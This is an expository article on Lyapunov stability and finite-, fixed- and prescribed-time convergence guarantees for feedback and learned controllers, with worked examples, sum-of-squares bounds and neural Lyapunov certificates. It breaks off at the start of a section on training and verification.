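# Finite-time convergence guarantees and Lyapunov stability for learned feedback controllers

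## What do Lyapunov stability and finite-time convergence each promise?

A feedback controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, measures a system and computes from the measurement how to act on it. Control theory describes the system by its state x, a list of numbers (such as positions, speeds or temperatures) that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will behave. The controller reads x and outputs an action u, such as a voltage or a torque, according to a rule called the policy, written π. If the system follows x′ = g(x, u), where x′ is the rate of change of x, then substituting π(x) for u gives x′ = g(x, π(x)), or x′ = f(x) for short. This combination of system and controller is called the closed loop. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a closed loop that starts there stays there. The target should be an equilibrium, and by convention we put it at the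 origin, x = 0.

Stability theory, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov founded in his 1892 thesis, concerns whether the state of a closed loop that starts away from its equilibrium stays close to it, and whether it returns. Control theorists did not systematically study when it returns until much later.

Reinforcement learning is one way to get a policy. The designer defines a reward for each moment, for instance a penalty on the distance to the target and on the effort spent, and an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. Researchers call the controller an agent and the controlled system its environment; *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) gives both vocabularies side by side. Later rewards count for less, because a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. *Optimistic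 critics can empower small actors* (2025) describes the role of this factor as discouraging long waits for reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent as much. Many algorithms also train a critic, which estimates the discounted future reward from each state. After a step, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the critic's estimate and the sum of the reward received and the discounted estimate for the next state. As *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains, the algorithm uses this error to improve the policy network (the "actor").

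A policy can be optimal in this sense and still fail to stabilise the system. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) revisits a one-dimensional system from earlier work, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), with a cost of x² + u² at each step. The optimal policy stabilises this system only if γ is above 1/3. The paper's formula for that policy implies that at γ = 0.3 the state grows by about 8 percent per step, because the discount gives the future cost of a growing state too little weight to justify preventing the growth. At γ = 0.9 the state shrinks to 42 percent of its previous value at each step.

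### Staying close and coming back

The weakest of the standard properties is Lyapunov stability. The origin is Lyapunov stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that

|x(0)| < δ implies |x(t)| < ε for all t ≥ 0.

Lyapunov stability means that you can keep the state as close to the equilibrium as you like, forever, by starting it close enough. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down has this property because a small push produces only a small swing, even though the swing never dies out.

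Asymptotic stability requires the origin to be Lyapunov stable and also requires x(t) to tend to 0 as t → ∞ from every starting state in some neighbourhood of the origin. Friction gives the pendulum this property. The set of starting states from which the state converges is the region of attraction, and if it is the whole space, the property is global. In a review of these notions, *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control*, Bingöl (2026) calls asymptotic stability a qualitative guarantee, since it fixes neither a convergence rate nor a settling time.

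Exponential stability does fix a rate. It requires positive constants c and λ such that

|x(t)| ≤ c |x(0)| e^(−λt) for all t ≥ 0,

for all starting states within some radius of the origin, or from everywhere if the property is global. Here λ is the rate of decay and c allows for an initial overshoot.

Lyapunov's method proves such properties without solving the equations of motion. It requires a function V that is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory, so that V′ < 0 except at the origin. V is modelled on the energy of a system with friction, but it need not be a physical energy. If V meets these conditions in a neighbourhood of the origin, the origin is asymptotically stable. The origin is globally asymptotically stable if V meets them everywhere and grows without limit as |x| does.

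### Three systems with the same label

The three closed loops below each have one state variable, x, which starts at 1. Time is in seconds, and sgn(x) is the sign of x, +1 or −1.

| Closed loop | Solution from x = 1 | Within 0.1 | Within 0.01 | Within 0.0001 | Exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = −x³ | 1/√(1 + 2t) | 49.5 s | 5,000 s | 50,000,000 s | never |
| x′ = −x | e^(−t) | 2.3 s | 4.6 s | 9.2 s | never |
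| x′ = −sgn(x)\|x\|^(1/2) | (1 − t/2)² until t = 2, then 0 | 1.4 s | 1.8 s | 1.98 s | 2 s |

All three systems are globally asymptotically stable, and the Lyapunov function V = x² proves it for each. Its derivative V′ = 2x·x′ is −2x⁴ for the cubic system, −2x² for the linear one and −2|x|^(3/2) for the square-root one, all negative for every x other than zero. The proof uses only the sign of V′, although its size determines how fast the system converges. From a proof of asymptotic stability alone, an engineer can't tell a controller that reaches zero in two seconds from one that takes 83 minutes to get within one percent (or 19 months to get within a hundredth of a percent).

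The systems differ in their speed close to the target. At x = 0.01, the cubic system moves at one millionth of a unit per second, the linear system at a hundredth, and the square-root system at a tenth.

Jagt and Peet (2026), in *Lyapunov Functions can Exactly Quantify Rate Performance of Nonlinear Differential Equations*, regard exponential stability as relatively uncommon among substantially nonlinear systems, so the cubic system is not a contrived bad case. They use it as their example of a stable system that is not exponentially stable, and they call the slower kind of decay rational stability. Its defining bound is |x(t)|^p ≤ M|x(0)|^p / (1 + |x(0)|^p kt), for a whole number p and positive constants M and k. The cubic system satisfies it with p = 2, M = 1 and k = 2.

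The square-root system belongs to a family that Moulay and Perruquetti (2008) solve explicitly in *Finite time stability conditions for non autonomous continuous systems*. For x′ = −sgn(x)|x|^a, with a between 0 and 1, the state reaches zero at time |x(0)|^(1−a)/(1−a), which is 2 seconds for a = 1/2 and x(0) = 1. They also point out that reaching zero in finite time requires a right-hand side that isn't Lipschitz continuous at the origin. A function is Lipschitz continuous if it changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in its input. The square root fails this condition at zero, where its graph is vertical. According to Bhat and Bernstein (1997), in *Finite-Time Stability of Homogeneous Systems*, most available feedback design methods produce Lipschitz closed loops, which converge exponentially at best and so never exactly reach the equilibrium.

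### From arrival to a deadline

In 2000, Bhat and Bernstein, in *Finite-time stability of continuous autonomous systems*, gave the square-root kind of behaviour its formal theory. The origin is finite-time stable if it is Lyapunov stable and if, for every starting state x₀ in some neighbourhood, there is a finite time T(x₀) such that

x(t) = 0 for all t ≥ T(x₀).

The smallest such time is the settling time, and T, as a function of the starting state, is the settling-time function. The state has to reach zero and stay there, so a trajectory that passes through zero and leaves hasn't settled.

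A finite-time stable system can take longer to get close to its target than a linear one. If the three systems start from x = 100 instead of x = 1, the square-root system takes 19.8 seconds to come within 0.01 of the target and 20 seconds to reach it, while the linear system comes within 0.01 after 9.2 seconds. Far from the target, the square-root system's correction is weak, so its settling time grows without limit as the starting distance increases. Finite-time stability alone therefore doesn't tell us how long the system could take to arrive if we don't know how far away it will start.

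The cubic system, hopeless near the target, is excellent far away from it. It goes from 100 to 1 in half a second, where the linear system takes 4.6 seconds and the square-root system 18. In fact it gets below 1 within half a second from any starting state at all. That suggests adding the two laws together:

x′ = −sgn(x)|x|^(1/2) − x³.

The cubic term alone would bring the state down to 1 within 0.5 seconds, and the square-root term alone would take it from 1 to 0 in 2 seconds. Both terms push the state toward zero, so the combined system arrives within 2.5 seconds from any starting state. This property is called fixed-time stability, which means finite-time stability with a single constant T_max such that T(x₀) ≤ T_max for all starting states x₀. Bingöl traces the notion to a 2012 paper by Polyakov. T_max is an upper limit, and trajectories that start closer to zero still arrive sooner.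 The limit may also be loose. The exact worst case for the combined system, found by integrating 1/(x^(1/2) + x³) from zero to infinity, is about 2.14 seconds.

So far the equations have determined the deadline. With predefined-time stability, the designer picks a time T_c beforehand, and some setting of the controller's parameters must give T(x₀) ≤ T_c from all starting states. Multiplying the whole right-hand side of the combined system by an adjustable gain k gives an example. The system then runs k times faster, and k = 2.5/T_c meets any chosen T_c. Predefined-time stability is therefore a property of a family of controllers with an adjustable parameter, and a single closed loop with all its parameters fixed can't have it.

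Does every fixed-time design have a knob like this? Jiménez-Rodríguez, Muñoz-Vázquez and colleagues (2019), in *A Lyapunov-like Characterization of Predefined-Time Stability*, give one that doesn't, in spite of having two adjustable parameters:

x′ = −(1/ρ₁) sgn(x)|x|^ρ₂ − ρ₁ sgn(x)|x|^(2−ρ₂), with ρ₁ > 0 and 0 < ρ₂ < 1.

Raising ρ₁ strengthens the term that dominates far from the target and weakens the one that dominates near it, and these effects cancel exactly in the worst case. The worst-case settling time is π/(2(1−ρ₂)), which stays above π/2, or about 1.57 seconds, for any tuning. Some authors call predefined-time stability "strong" only if the worst-case settling time equals T_c exactly, as it does for the combined system when k is 2.14/T_c. The "weak" form only requires T_c to be an upper bound.

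Prescribed-time control instead meets its deadline by making the control law depend explicitly on time. The simplest case is x′ = −x/(T_p − t), whose solution is a straight line, x(t) = x(0)(1 − t/T_p). From every nonzero starting state, it reaches zero exactly at the chosen time T_p. The multiplier 1/(T_p − t) grows without limit as t approaches T_p and is undefined at T_p, so showing that the state stays at zero afterwards requires a separate argument.

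Several of these properties can be ordered by strength. Predefined-time stability implies fixed-time stability for the chosen tuning, which implies finite-time stability, which implies asymptotic stability, which implies Lyapunov stability. Exponential stability falls outside this order. It implies asymptotic stability, but over the whole space it neither implies finite-time stability nor follows from it. The linear system is exponentially stable but never reaches the equilibrium. The square-root system reaches it in finite time, but after √x₀ seconds it still has a quarter of its starting distance to go. Since √x₀ can be arbitrarily large, no single pair c and λ fits all starting states. Bingöl also declines to rank prescribed-time control above predefined-time stability, because the two differ mainly in mechanism. The order reflects only what a proof establishes about time, so a controller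 with a weaker guarantee may well be faster, or use less effort, than one with a stronger guarantee.

### Other things called "finite-time"

The literature on learned controllers uses "finite-time" to mean several unrelated things, so anyone searching it for finite-time results will mostly have to work out which meaning applies.

In the theory of learning algorithms, a finite-time (or finite-sample) analysis bounds how far training has progressed after a limited number of updates or data points. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory*, Dong, Wang and Cui (2026) study an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic on one unbroken run of experience. They bound the average size of the policy gradient over K updates. This gradient is the slope of the expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters, and a small one means that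 training has nearly levelled off. Part of the bound shrinks like K^(−1/3) if the algorithm normalises its steps and like K^(−1/4) if it doesn't, so reducing that part tenfold takes 1,000 or 10,000 times as many updates. Another part can remain however long training continues. Because these results concern updates to the policy, they don't bound how many seconds the finished controller needs to bring a system to its target, or guarantee that it stabilises the system at all.

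An older tradition in control theory, which Bingöl traces to Kamenkov in 1953 and Dorato in 1961, uses "finite-time stability" to mean that the state stays bounded over a limited period. The designer fixes a time T and two sizes c₁ < c₂, and requires that a state which starts within size c₁ stay within size c₂ until T. The state doesn't have to converge, and the system doesn't need an equilibrium. An unstable system can qualify. With x′ = x the state grows exponentially, but if x² starts at no more than 1, it is still below 8 after one second, so with size measured by x² the system is "finite-time stable" for c₁ = 1, c₂ = 8 and T = 1. Bingöl calls this property short-time stability, which avoids confusion with finite-time convergence.

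Some Lyapunov functions are allowed to rise temporarily. *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (Doban and Lazar, 2016) defines a finite-time Lyapunov function as one that is lower after a fixed interval d, by an amount that depends on the state, but may rise in between. Such functions are easier to find than ordinary Lyapunov functions, but they prove only asymptotic stability. The slow cubic system has one, since x² is smaller after any interval d, yet it still takes the same 5,000 seconds. The generalized Lyapunov functions of Long and colleagues relax the condition in a similar way for controllers that act in discrete steps. A weighted average of V over the next M steps must be below its present value, where the weights average at least 1. This suits policies from reinforcement learning, because the critic's value function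 is a natural starting point for V but often doesn't fall at every step. This condition also proves only asymptotic stability, as the state may need any number of these M-step windows to get near the target.

### Exact arrival and arrival within a tolerance

Engineers usually define settling time as the time after which the output stays within 2 or 5 percent of its final value. By that definition, the linear system has a finite settling time, although it never reaches zero.

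The convention makes physical sense because a sensor can't distinguish zero from a number below its resolution, and real systems are always subject to disturbances. Suppose a constant push of 0.1 acts on each of the three systems. The cubic one comes to rest at 0.46, the linear one at 0.1 and the square-root one at 0.01. The square-root system stays much closer to its target than the others, but it no longer reaches zero exactly. If it starts from further out, it doesn't reach the new resting point in finite time either, though it does enter any interval around that point, however small, in finite time and stays there.

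Because exact convergence is difficult or even impossible to ensure under uncertainty, Jiménez-Rodríguez and colleagues define a weaker property. For any chosen time T_c and radius b, some setting of the parameters keeps |x(t)| below b at all times after T_c. Such results are called "practical", as in practical finite-time or practical predefined-time stability, and Bingöl finds that they dominate much of the recent work on learning-based control. The label doesn't specify the size of the final set, and a guarantee of reaching that set within one second has little value if the set is as wide as the room.

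For most purposes, then, the useful guarantee is that from any starting state in a given set, the system will come within a given tolerance of its target by a given time and stay within it. For example, *Bounding the Settling Time of Finite-Time Stable Systems using Sum of Squares* (2025) mentions that settling-time bounds can be used to schedule a sequence of predefined robot motions, each of which assumes some initial pose. The next motion can begin as soon as the arm is close enough to that pose for the motion to work.

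Exponential stability with known constants can give a guarantee of this form without finite-time stability, provided the starting distance has a known limit. The bound |x(t)| ≤ c|x(0)|e^(−λt) puts the state within ε of the target after at most (1/λ) ln(c|x(0)|/ε) seconds, and each further factor of ten in accuracy adds 2.3/λ seconds to that time. Without disturbances, finite-time stability gives a single time that covers every tolerance, and fixed-time stability removes the need to know the starting distance. A proof of asymptotic stability with no constants doesn't give a time for any tolerance.

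## How is a bound on convergence time proved?

Proving a bound on convergence time requires the size of V′ as well as its sign, and the standard method is to compare V′ with V.

The simplest such condition is V′ ≤ −cV for some constant c > 0, which means that V loses at least a fixed fraction of its current value per second. Dividing by V gives (ln V)′ ≤ −c, and integrating from 0 to t gives

V(t) ≤ V(0)e^(−ct).

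If V also lies between c₁|x|² and c₂|x|² for positive constants c₁ and c₂, then |x(t)| ≤ √(c₂/c₁)·|x(0)|·e^(−ct/2), which is exponential stability with both constants known. Conversely, Jagt and Peet prove that if a closed loop with a Lipschitz right-hand side decays exponentially at some rate, any slightly lower rate can in principle be proved with a Lyapunov function.

But the guaranteed speed of descent, cV, shrinks in proportion to V, so V may never reach zero. A proof that V reaches zero in finite time needs a guaranteed speed that shrinks more slowly than V.

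### Integrating a fractional power

Finite-time proofs use the condition

V′ ≤ −cV^a, with c > 0 and 0 < a < 1.

When V is small, V^a is much larger than V. With a = 1/2 and V = 0.0001 it is 0.01, so V has to fall a hundred times faster than the exponential condition with the same c would require. To get a time from this, apply the chain rule to V^(1−a) while V is still positive:

(V^(1−a))′ = (1−a)V^(−a)V′ ≤ −c(1−a).

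So V^(1−a) starts at V(0)^(1−a), falls by at least c(1−a) every second, and can't go below zero. It must reach zero by the time

T ≤ V(0)^(1−a) / (c(1−a)).

Once V reaches zero, it stays there because it can't increase, and the state stays at the origin because V is positive everywhere else. For the square-root system x′ = −sgn(x)|x|^(1/2) with V = x², V′ = −2V^(3/4). The formula then gives a bound of 2√|x(0)|, which is the exact settling time.

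Nothing in the argument depends on V^a in particular. In their 2008 paper Moulay and Perruquetti allow any condition V′ ≤ −r(V), where r is positive away from zero, and obtain

T ≤ ∫ dz/r(z), integrated from 0 to V(0),

provided that the integral is finite. For r(z) = cz it is infinite, because the logarithm diverges at zero, and for r(z) = cz^a it gives the formula above. The justification is the comparison lemma: if v′ ≤ −r(v), and w solves w′ = −r(w) from the same starting value, then v never exceeds w. A closed loop with a dozen state variables is thereby reduced to one equation in one variable.

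Moulay and Perruquetti's two-variable example gives an idea of how much work this saves. With their exponent set to 1/2, it is

x₁′ = −sgn(x₁)|x₁|^(1/2) − x₁³ + x₂
x₂′ = −sgn(x₂)|x₂|^(1/2) − x₂³ − x₁.

The last term in each line makes the state circle the origin as it approaches, and solving the equations by hand looks hopeless. But take V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2. The circling terms cancel in V′, the cubic terms only help, and what remains is V′ ≤ −(2V)^(3/4). The settling time is therefore at most 2√|x(0)|, the same as for the one-variable system. (The paper itself settles for a constant about 1.7 times as large.)

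### Does a suitable V always exist?

Bhat and Bernstein proved in their 2000 paper that the condition V′ ≤ −cV^a implies the time bound, and they also proved a converse. V only needs to be continuous. Where its derivative doesn't exist, V′ is an upper limit of difference quotients. If the inequality holds only in some region around the origin, the bound applies to starting states in any set {V ≤ constant} inside that region, because V doesn't increase and so the state can't leave the set.

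The other half is the converse. Suppose that the origin is finite-time stable and that the settling-time function T(x) is continuous there. As Moulay and Perruquetti recount in *Lyapunov-based approach for finite time stability and stabilization* (2005), Bhat and Bernstein's proof takes V = T^(1/(1−a)). Along any trajectory the remaining time falls by one second per second, so T′ = −1, and

V′ = −(1/(1−a)) T^(a/(1−a)) = −V^a/(1−a).

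So the inequality holds with equality, c is 1/(1−a), and the time bound is exactly T. The method can therefore give a sharp bound in principle, but constructing this V requires already knowing the settling time.

Requiring V to be continuous limits which systems this method covers. If a continuous V satisfies the inequality, then the settling time T is at most a constant times V^(1−a), which tends to zero at the origin. In some finite-time stable systems, T does not tend to zero as the starting state approaches the origin, so no such V exists. Moulay and Perruquetti (2005) give a criterion that also covers these systems, but they concede that it is hard to apply because it involves an integral along the trajectories, which are generally unknown.

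The construction also makes the smoothness of V depend on that of T. For the square-root system, T = 2√|x| has a vertical slope at the origin, but its fourth power, 16x², is smooth. In general, Bhat and Bernstein's converse theorem guarantees only a continuous V, and they mention in their 1997 paper finite-time stable systems for which no continuously differentiable V satisfies the inequality. A search limited to smooth functions can therefore fail even when the system converges in finite time. However, Moulay and Perruquetti show that V can be smooth everywhere except at the origin if T is Lipschitz near every nonzero state.

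The fractional power is partly a matter of convenience. If W = V^(1−a), the inequality becomes W′ ≤ −c(1−a), so W decreases at least at a constant rate. Jagt and Peet use conditions of this form, which they trace to a 1966 paper by Roxin. With the fractional version, one can often choose a familiar, differentiable function for V, such as x², where W would have a kink or a cusp at the target.

Designers can also use the inequality to choose the action u. If u enters the equations linearly, V′ has the form A(x) + B(x)u, and the designer can look for a u that makes V′ less than −cV^a. Moulay and Perruquetti prove that a continuous finite-time controller with a well-behaved settling time exists exactly when, for some V, such a u exists at every state and small actions suffice near the origin.

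### A bound for every starting distance

The bound V(0)^(1−a)/(c(1−a)) grows without limit as the starting state moves away. Andrey Polyakov's 2012 condition removes this dependence by adding a second power:

V′ ≤ −αV^p − βV^q, with α, β > 0 and 0 < p < 1 < q.

To bound the time, split the descent at V = 1. While V is above 1, drop the first term, so that V′ ≤ −βV^q. Then

(V^(−(q−1)))′ = −(q−1)V^(−q)V′ ≥ β(q−1).

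The quantity V^(−(q−1)) is above zero however large V(0) is, and it equals 1 when V = 1. Since it rises by at least β(q−1) per second, it gets there within 1/(β(q−1)) seconds. Once V is below 1, drop the second term instead and apply the finite-time formula from V = 1, which gives at most 1/(α(1−p)) seconds. Altogether,

T ≤ 1/(α(1−p)) + 1/(β(q−1)).

The higher power dominates far from the target, and the lower one brings the state the rest of the way, as in the combined system x′ = −sgn(x)|x|^(1/2) − x³. With V = |x|, the formula again gives 2.5 seconds for that system. With β = 1 and q = 2, V falls to 1 in less than a second, whether it starts at a thousand or a billion.

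The far term is useful even on its own. Polyakov's 2012 paper, *Nonlinear feedback design for fixed-time stabilization of Linear Control Systems*, contains two families of controllers. The first uses polynomial feedback to bring the state into a chosen neighbourhood of the target within an adjustable time, whatever the starting state. The second is built on sliding-mode algorithms, which switch the action abruptly, and brings the state exactly to the target. Polyakov and Krstic (2023), in *Fixed-time Stabilization with a Prescribed Constant Settling Time by Static Feedback*, point to earlier work with uniformly bounded settling times and credit the 2012 paper with the name "fixed-time stability".

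According to *On the design of new classes of fixed-time stable systems* (2019), a converse also holds for fixed-time stability: every fixed-time stable system with a continuous settling-time function has a Lyapunov function that satisfies a suitable inequality. Other powers of V are also possible. Furtat (2025), in *Fast Fixed-time Convergence in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses a negative power for part of the motion, so that the guaranteed speed rises as V falls.

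### How loose is the standard bound?

Each half of the derivation ignores one of the two terms, so the sum overestimates the time. Aldana-López, Gómez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing the settling time estimation of a class of fixed-time stable systems*, calculate the exact worst case by integrating over the whole descent at once. For V′ = −αV^p − βV^q it is

T_max = (1/α)(α/β)^m · π/((q−p) sin(πm)), where m = (1−p)/(q−p).

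In the symmetric case p = 1−s and q = 1+s, the formula reduces to π/(2s√(αβ)). If also α = β, the standard bound is only 27 percent too long. For the more general law V′ = −(αV^p + βV^q)^k, the formula involves the Gamma function.

The standard bound can be much looser. Aldana-López and colleagues take p = 1/2, q = 3, k = 3/2, α = 4 and β = 1/4, and scale the system so that its true worst-case convergence time is 1 second. The standard formula gives 4.43 seconds. They also set α = ϱ and β = 1/ϱ and vary ϱ, rescaling each time to keep the true worst case at 1 second. The standard bound is tightest at ϱ = 1, where it is 1.125 seconds, and goes to infinity as ϱ becomes very large or very small.

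Most of this looseness comes from splitting at V = 1, which is an arbitrary choice. The derivation works for a split at any level, and the estimate is lowest when the split is where the two terms are equal, αV^p = βV^q. In the example that is V ≈ 3.03, and moving the split there lowers the estimate from 4.43 seconds to 1.125. For k = 1, the estimate with the best split is never more than twice the exact value, because αV^p + βV^q is at most twice its larger term.

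An overestimate is safe because the system arrives early, but a designer who trusts the 4.43 seconds and needs convergence within 1 second will make the controller 4.43 times as aggressive as necessary. Aldana-López and colleagues warn that such over-tuned gains mean larger control actions and more sensitivity to measurement noise.

The exact formula can still overestimate the convergence time, because it is exact only for the scalar equation that bounds V. If V falls faster than the inequality requires over most of the state space, as it usually does with several state variables, the system will converge well before the calculated time.

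### Choosing the deadline

The adjustable gain that let the combined system meet any chosen deadline works in the Lyapunov condition too. Write γ for the worst-case time of V′ = −(αV^p + βV^q)^k, and require

V′ ≤ −(γ/T_c)(αV^p + βV^q)^k.

V then reaches zero by T_c.

Aldana-López and colleagues apply this to x′ = u + Δ, where Δ is an unknown disturbance of size at most δ. Their controller is

u = −[(γ/T_c)(α|x|^p + β|x|^q)^k + ζ] sgn(x), with ζ ≥ δ.

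With V = |x|, the derivative V′ contains the extra terms −ζ + Δ·sgn(x), whose sum is never positive, so the required inequality still holds and so does the deadline T_c. However, the action jumps by 2ζ whenever x changes sign. Without the disturbance term, halving T_c doubles the action at every state.

The simplest prescribed-time law, x′ = −x/(T_p − t), becomes more useful with an extra constant k:

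x′ = −kx/(T_p − t), with k > 0.

Dividing by x and integrating gives ln|x(t)| = ln|x(0)| + k ln((T_p − t)/T_p), so

x(t) = x(0)(1 − t/T_p)^k.

The arrival time is T_p whatever k is, but the action depends on k. If the controller sets x′ directly, the action it needs is

u(t) = −(k·x(0)/T_p)(1 − t/T_p)^(k−1).

For k < 1 the control action grows without limit as the deadline approaches. For k = 1 it is constant until the deadline, when it must drop abruptly to zero, and for k > 1 it decreases gradually to zero. The gain k/(T_p − t) becomes infinite in all three cases, but for k > 1 the state it multiplies shrinks faster than the gain grows. *Prescribed-Time Control and Its Latest Developments* (2022) uses the same condition, a gain constant above 1, to prove that the action stays bounded for a more general system with an extra forcing term. Measurement noise does not shrink with the state,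 so the growing gain amplifies it.

This works because a change of time variable turns the law into ordinary exponential decay. Let τ = ln(T_p/(T_p − t)), which runs from 0 to infinity as t runs from 0 to T_p. In terms of τ, the law becomes dx/dτ = −kx. A prescribed-time proof can therefore be an asymptotic proof in τ. *Prescribed-Time Regulation of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems with Unknown Input Gain* (2021) takes this approach for systems with unknown parameters. Its proof shows that solutions exist for all τ, and so right up to the deadline. It also shows that certain of the controller's internal signals grow no faster than a polynomial in τ, which is slow enough for the exponential decay to outweigh.

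The two kinds of deadline require very different initial speeds. From x = 100, the combined law x′ = −sgn(x)|x|^(1/2) − x³ starts at about a million units per second and reaches zero within 2.5 seconds. The prescribed-time law with k = 2 and T_p = 2.5 starts at 80 units per second, but unlike the combined law, it needs a clock.

### Homogeneity

Some closed loops arrive in finite time even though the natural V fails the fractional-power condition. Consider a cart on a frictionless track, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, so that x₁′ = x₂ and the mass times x₂′ equals the force u. Bhat and Bernstein's 1997 paper brings it to rest at the origin with a family of controllers, one of which is

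u = −sgn(x₂)|x₂|^(1/2) − sgn(x₁)|x₁|^(1/3).

The natural V is the kinetic energy plus (3/4)|x₁|^(4/3), and its derivative is −|x₂|^(3/2). This is zero whenever the cart is momentarily at rest, however far it is from the origin, so V′ ≤ −cV^a can't hold. LaSalle's theorem, a standard extension of Lyapunov's method, still proves asymptotic stability, since the cart can remain at rest only at the origin, but it doesn't bound the convergence time.

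The convergence time comes from a scaling property. Multiplying the starting position by s^(3/2) and the starting velocity by s, for any s > 0, scales the whole trajectory by the same factors and makes it take s^(1/2) times as long. A cart released from rest eight times as far away (s = 4) therefore takes exactly twice as long to arrive.

In general, a system x′ = f(x) is homogeneous of degree d, with positive weights r₁, …, rₙ, if

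f_i(s^(r₁)x₁, …, s^(rₙ)xₙ) = s^(d+r_i) f_i(x₁, …, xₙ) for each i and all s > 0.

For the cart, the weights are 3/2 and 1 and the degree d is −1/2. Scaling the starting state by s multiplies all times by s^(−d). Suppose the origin is asymptotically stable and every trajectory of size 1, measured in a way that respects the weights, shrinks to size 1/2 within τ₀ seconds. The next halving takes at most 2^d·τ₀ seconds, the one after that 4^d·τ₀, and so on. If d is negative, these times form a convergent geometric series, and all the infinitely many halvings together take at most τ₀/(1 − 2^d) seconds.

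The one-variable systems compared earlier fit this pattern. The square-root system has degree −1/2, and each halving takes 71 percent as long as the one before. The linear system has degree 0, and every halving takes 0.69 seconds. The cubic system has degree 2, so each halving takes four times as long as the last.

Bhat and Bernstein prove that a homogeneous system is finite-time stable exactly when it is asymptotically stable and has negative degree. Instead of searching for a special V, one can therefore give an ordinary stability proof and count exponents. For the cart, the controller doesn't depend on the mass. But the theorem doesn't supply τ₀, so it proves that an arrival time exists without giving a number. It also applies only to equations that scale exactly, and gravity or ordinary friction often breaks that scaling. Fixed-time stability has a similar test, using one degree near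 the target and another far away, and Aldana-López and colleagues note that it too usually leaves the time bound unknown.

### Searching for V by computer

All these arguments except the scaling one start from a known V. When the system's equations are polynomial, sum-of-squares programming can automate the search for V. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials, such as x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y², is never negative. Convex optimisation can search for coefficients of V that make both V and the amount by which V′ falls below its required bound sums of squares.

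Finite-time stability doesn't fit this scheme directly. A polynomial right-hand side is Lipschitz near the origin, so it can't bring the state to the origin in finite time, and the dynamics need fractional powers. *Bounding the Settling Time of Finite-Time Stable Systems using Sum of Squares*, by Kisole, Garg and Peet, removes these powers by changing variables. Its first example is x′ = −sgn(x)|x|^(2/3). Substituting x = sgn(z)|z|³ gives z′ = −sgn(z)/3, which is motion at constant speed. The program then finds V = 5.42z⁴, or 5.42|x|^(4/3) in the original variable, which gives a bound of 3.61|x(0)|^(1/3) seconds.

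From x = 1.2, the bound is 3.84 seconds. The simulated settling time was 3.14 seconds and the exact one, found by integration, is 3.19 seconds, so the bound is about 20 percent too long. Differentiating the same V by hand gives the exact settling time, so the excess comes from the constants used to derive the bound, not from the choice of V.

Their second example has two variables,

x₁′ = −sgn(x₁)|x₁|^(1/2) + x₂^(1/3), x₂′ = −x₂^(1/3),

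and from (1.3, 0.8) the paper gives a bound of 3.28 seconds against 3.03 in simulation. This one needs a correction. The proof starts from V ≤ K|z|^r and raises both sides to a power a, which should turn K into K^a, but it goes on to divide by K. That does no harm when K is at least 1. Here K is 0.2 and a is 2/3, so the slip overstates the rate of descent, and with the correct power the paper's conditions guarantee arrival only within about 5.6 seconds. The system does seem to arrive in about 3 seconds, but the proof doesn't establish 3.28.

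Jagt and Peet's later version sets this constant to 1, which avoids the problem, and it works with the constant-rate condition W′ ≤ −k. For the one-variable systems x′ = −(1/η)sgn(x)|x|^(1−η), with η = 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, the program recovers the exact settling time |x|^η. A harder test is a two-variable oscillator, a van der Pol system modified to have fractional powers. On the unit disc the program proves a rate of k = 0.2976, which means that for any invariant region inside the disc

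T ≤ 3.36(|x₁|^(2/3) + |x₂|^(2/3)) seconds.

The slowest of 1,000 simulated trajectories had a rate of 0.3107, so the proved time is at most about 4 percent too long.

The accuracy doesn't last as the region grows. Jagt and Peet repeat the calculation on larger invariant regions, each found inside a disc of radius R:

| R | Proved rate k | Simulated rate | Simulated ÷ proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2976 | 0.3107 | 1.04 |
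| 2 | 0.2612 | 0.3107 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.1805 | 0.3107 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 | 0.0397 | 0.2144 | 5.4 |
| 2.95 | 0.0157 | 0.1793 | 11 |

The largest of these regions nearly fill the region of attraction. The program can still prove finite-time stability there, but its bounds on convergence time are 5 to 11 times longer than the times estimated from simulations.

The other difficulty is that the number of coefficients in V grows quickly with the number of variables. In this example, V is a polynomial of degree 24 in two variables, which has up to 325 coefficients. A polynomial of the same degree in six variables, which is not many for a robot, would have up to 593,775. The method also requires a closed loop that becomes polynomial, or a ratio of polynomials, after a change of variables, and a neural network policy generally does not produce one.

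## What does a verified Lyapunov certificate for a neural controller say about time?

Sum-of-squares programming searches for a polynomial V. Neural Lyapunov control instead learns V together with a neural network policy, and a verifier then tries to prove that V decreases throughout some region. Some reinforcement learning methods use the critic as V. If the verifier also proves a rate of decrease, a time bound follows, though most papers don't derive it.

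The usual baseline is Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. They treat the closed loop in discrete time, with one control action per step, and require

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(current state), with 0 < κ < 1.

This condition must hold at every state in a chosen box where V is below a threshold ρ, and the next state must also lie in the box. A trajectory that starts in this region then never leaves it, and V falls by at least a fraction κ of its value at every step.

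Earlier methods imposed the inequality on the whole box and kept only the largest set {V < constant} that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues compare the two rules on a two-variable system in which each variable shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step, with V = |x|² and a square box of side 2. The older rule certifies only the largest disc inside the square, while theirs certifies the whole square. The difference matters more for their simplified model of a quadrotor drone, which moves in a vertical plane. Under the older rule, their search always found violations because the box included states from which the drone couldn't recover.

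### Training and verification

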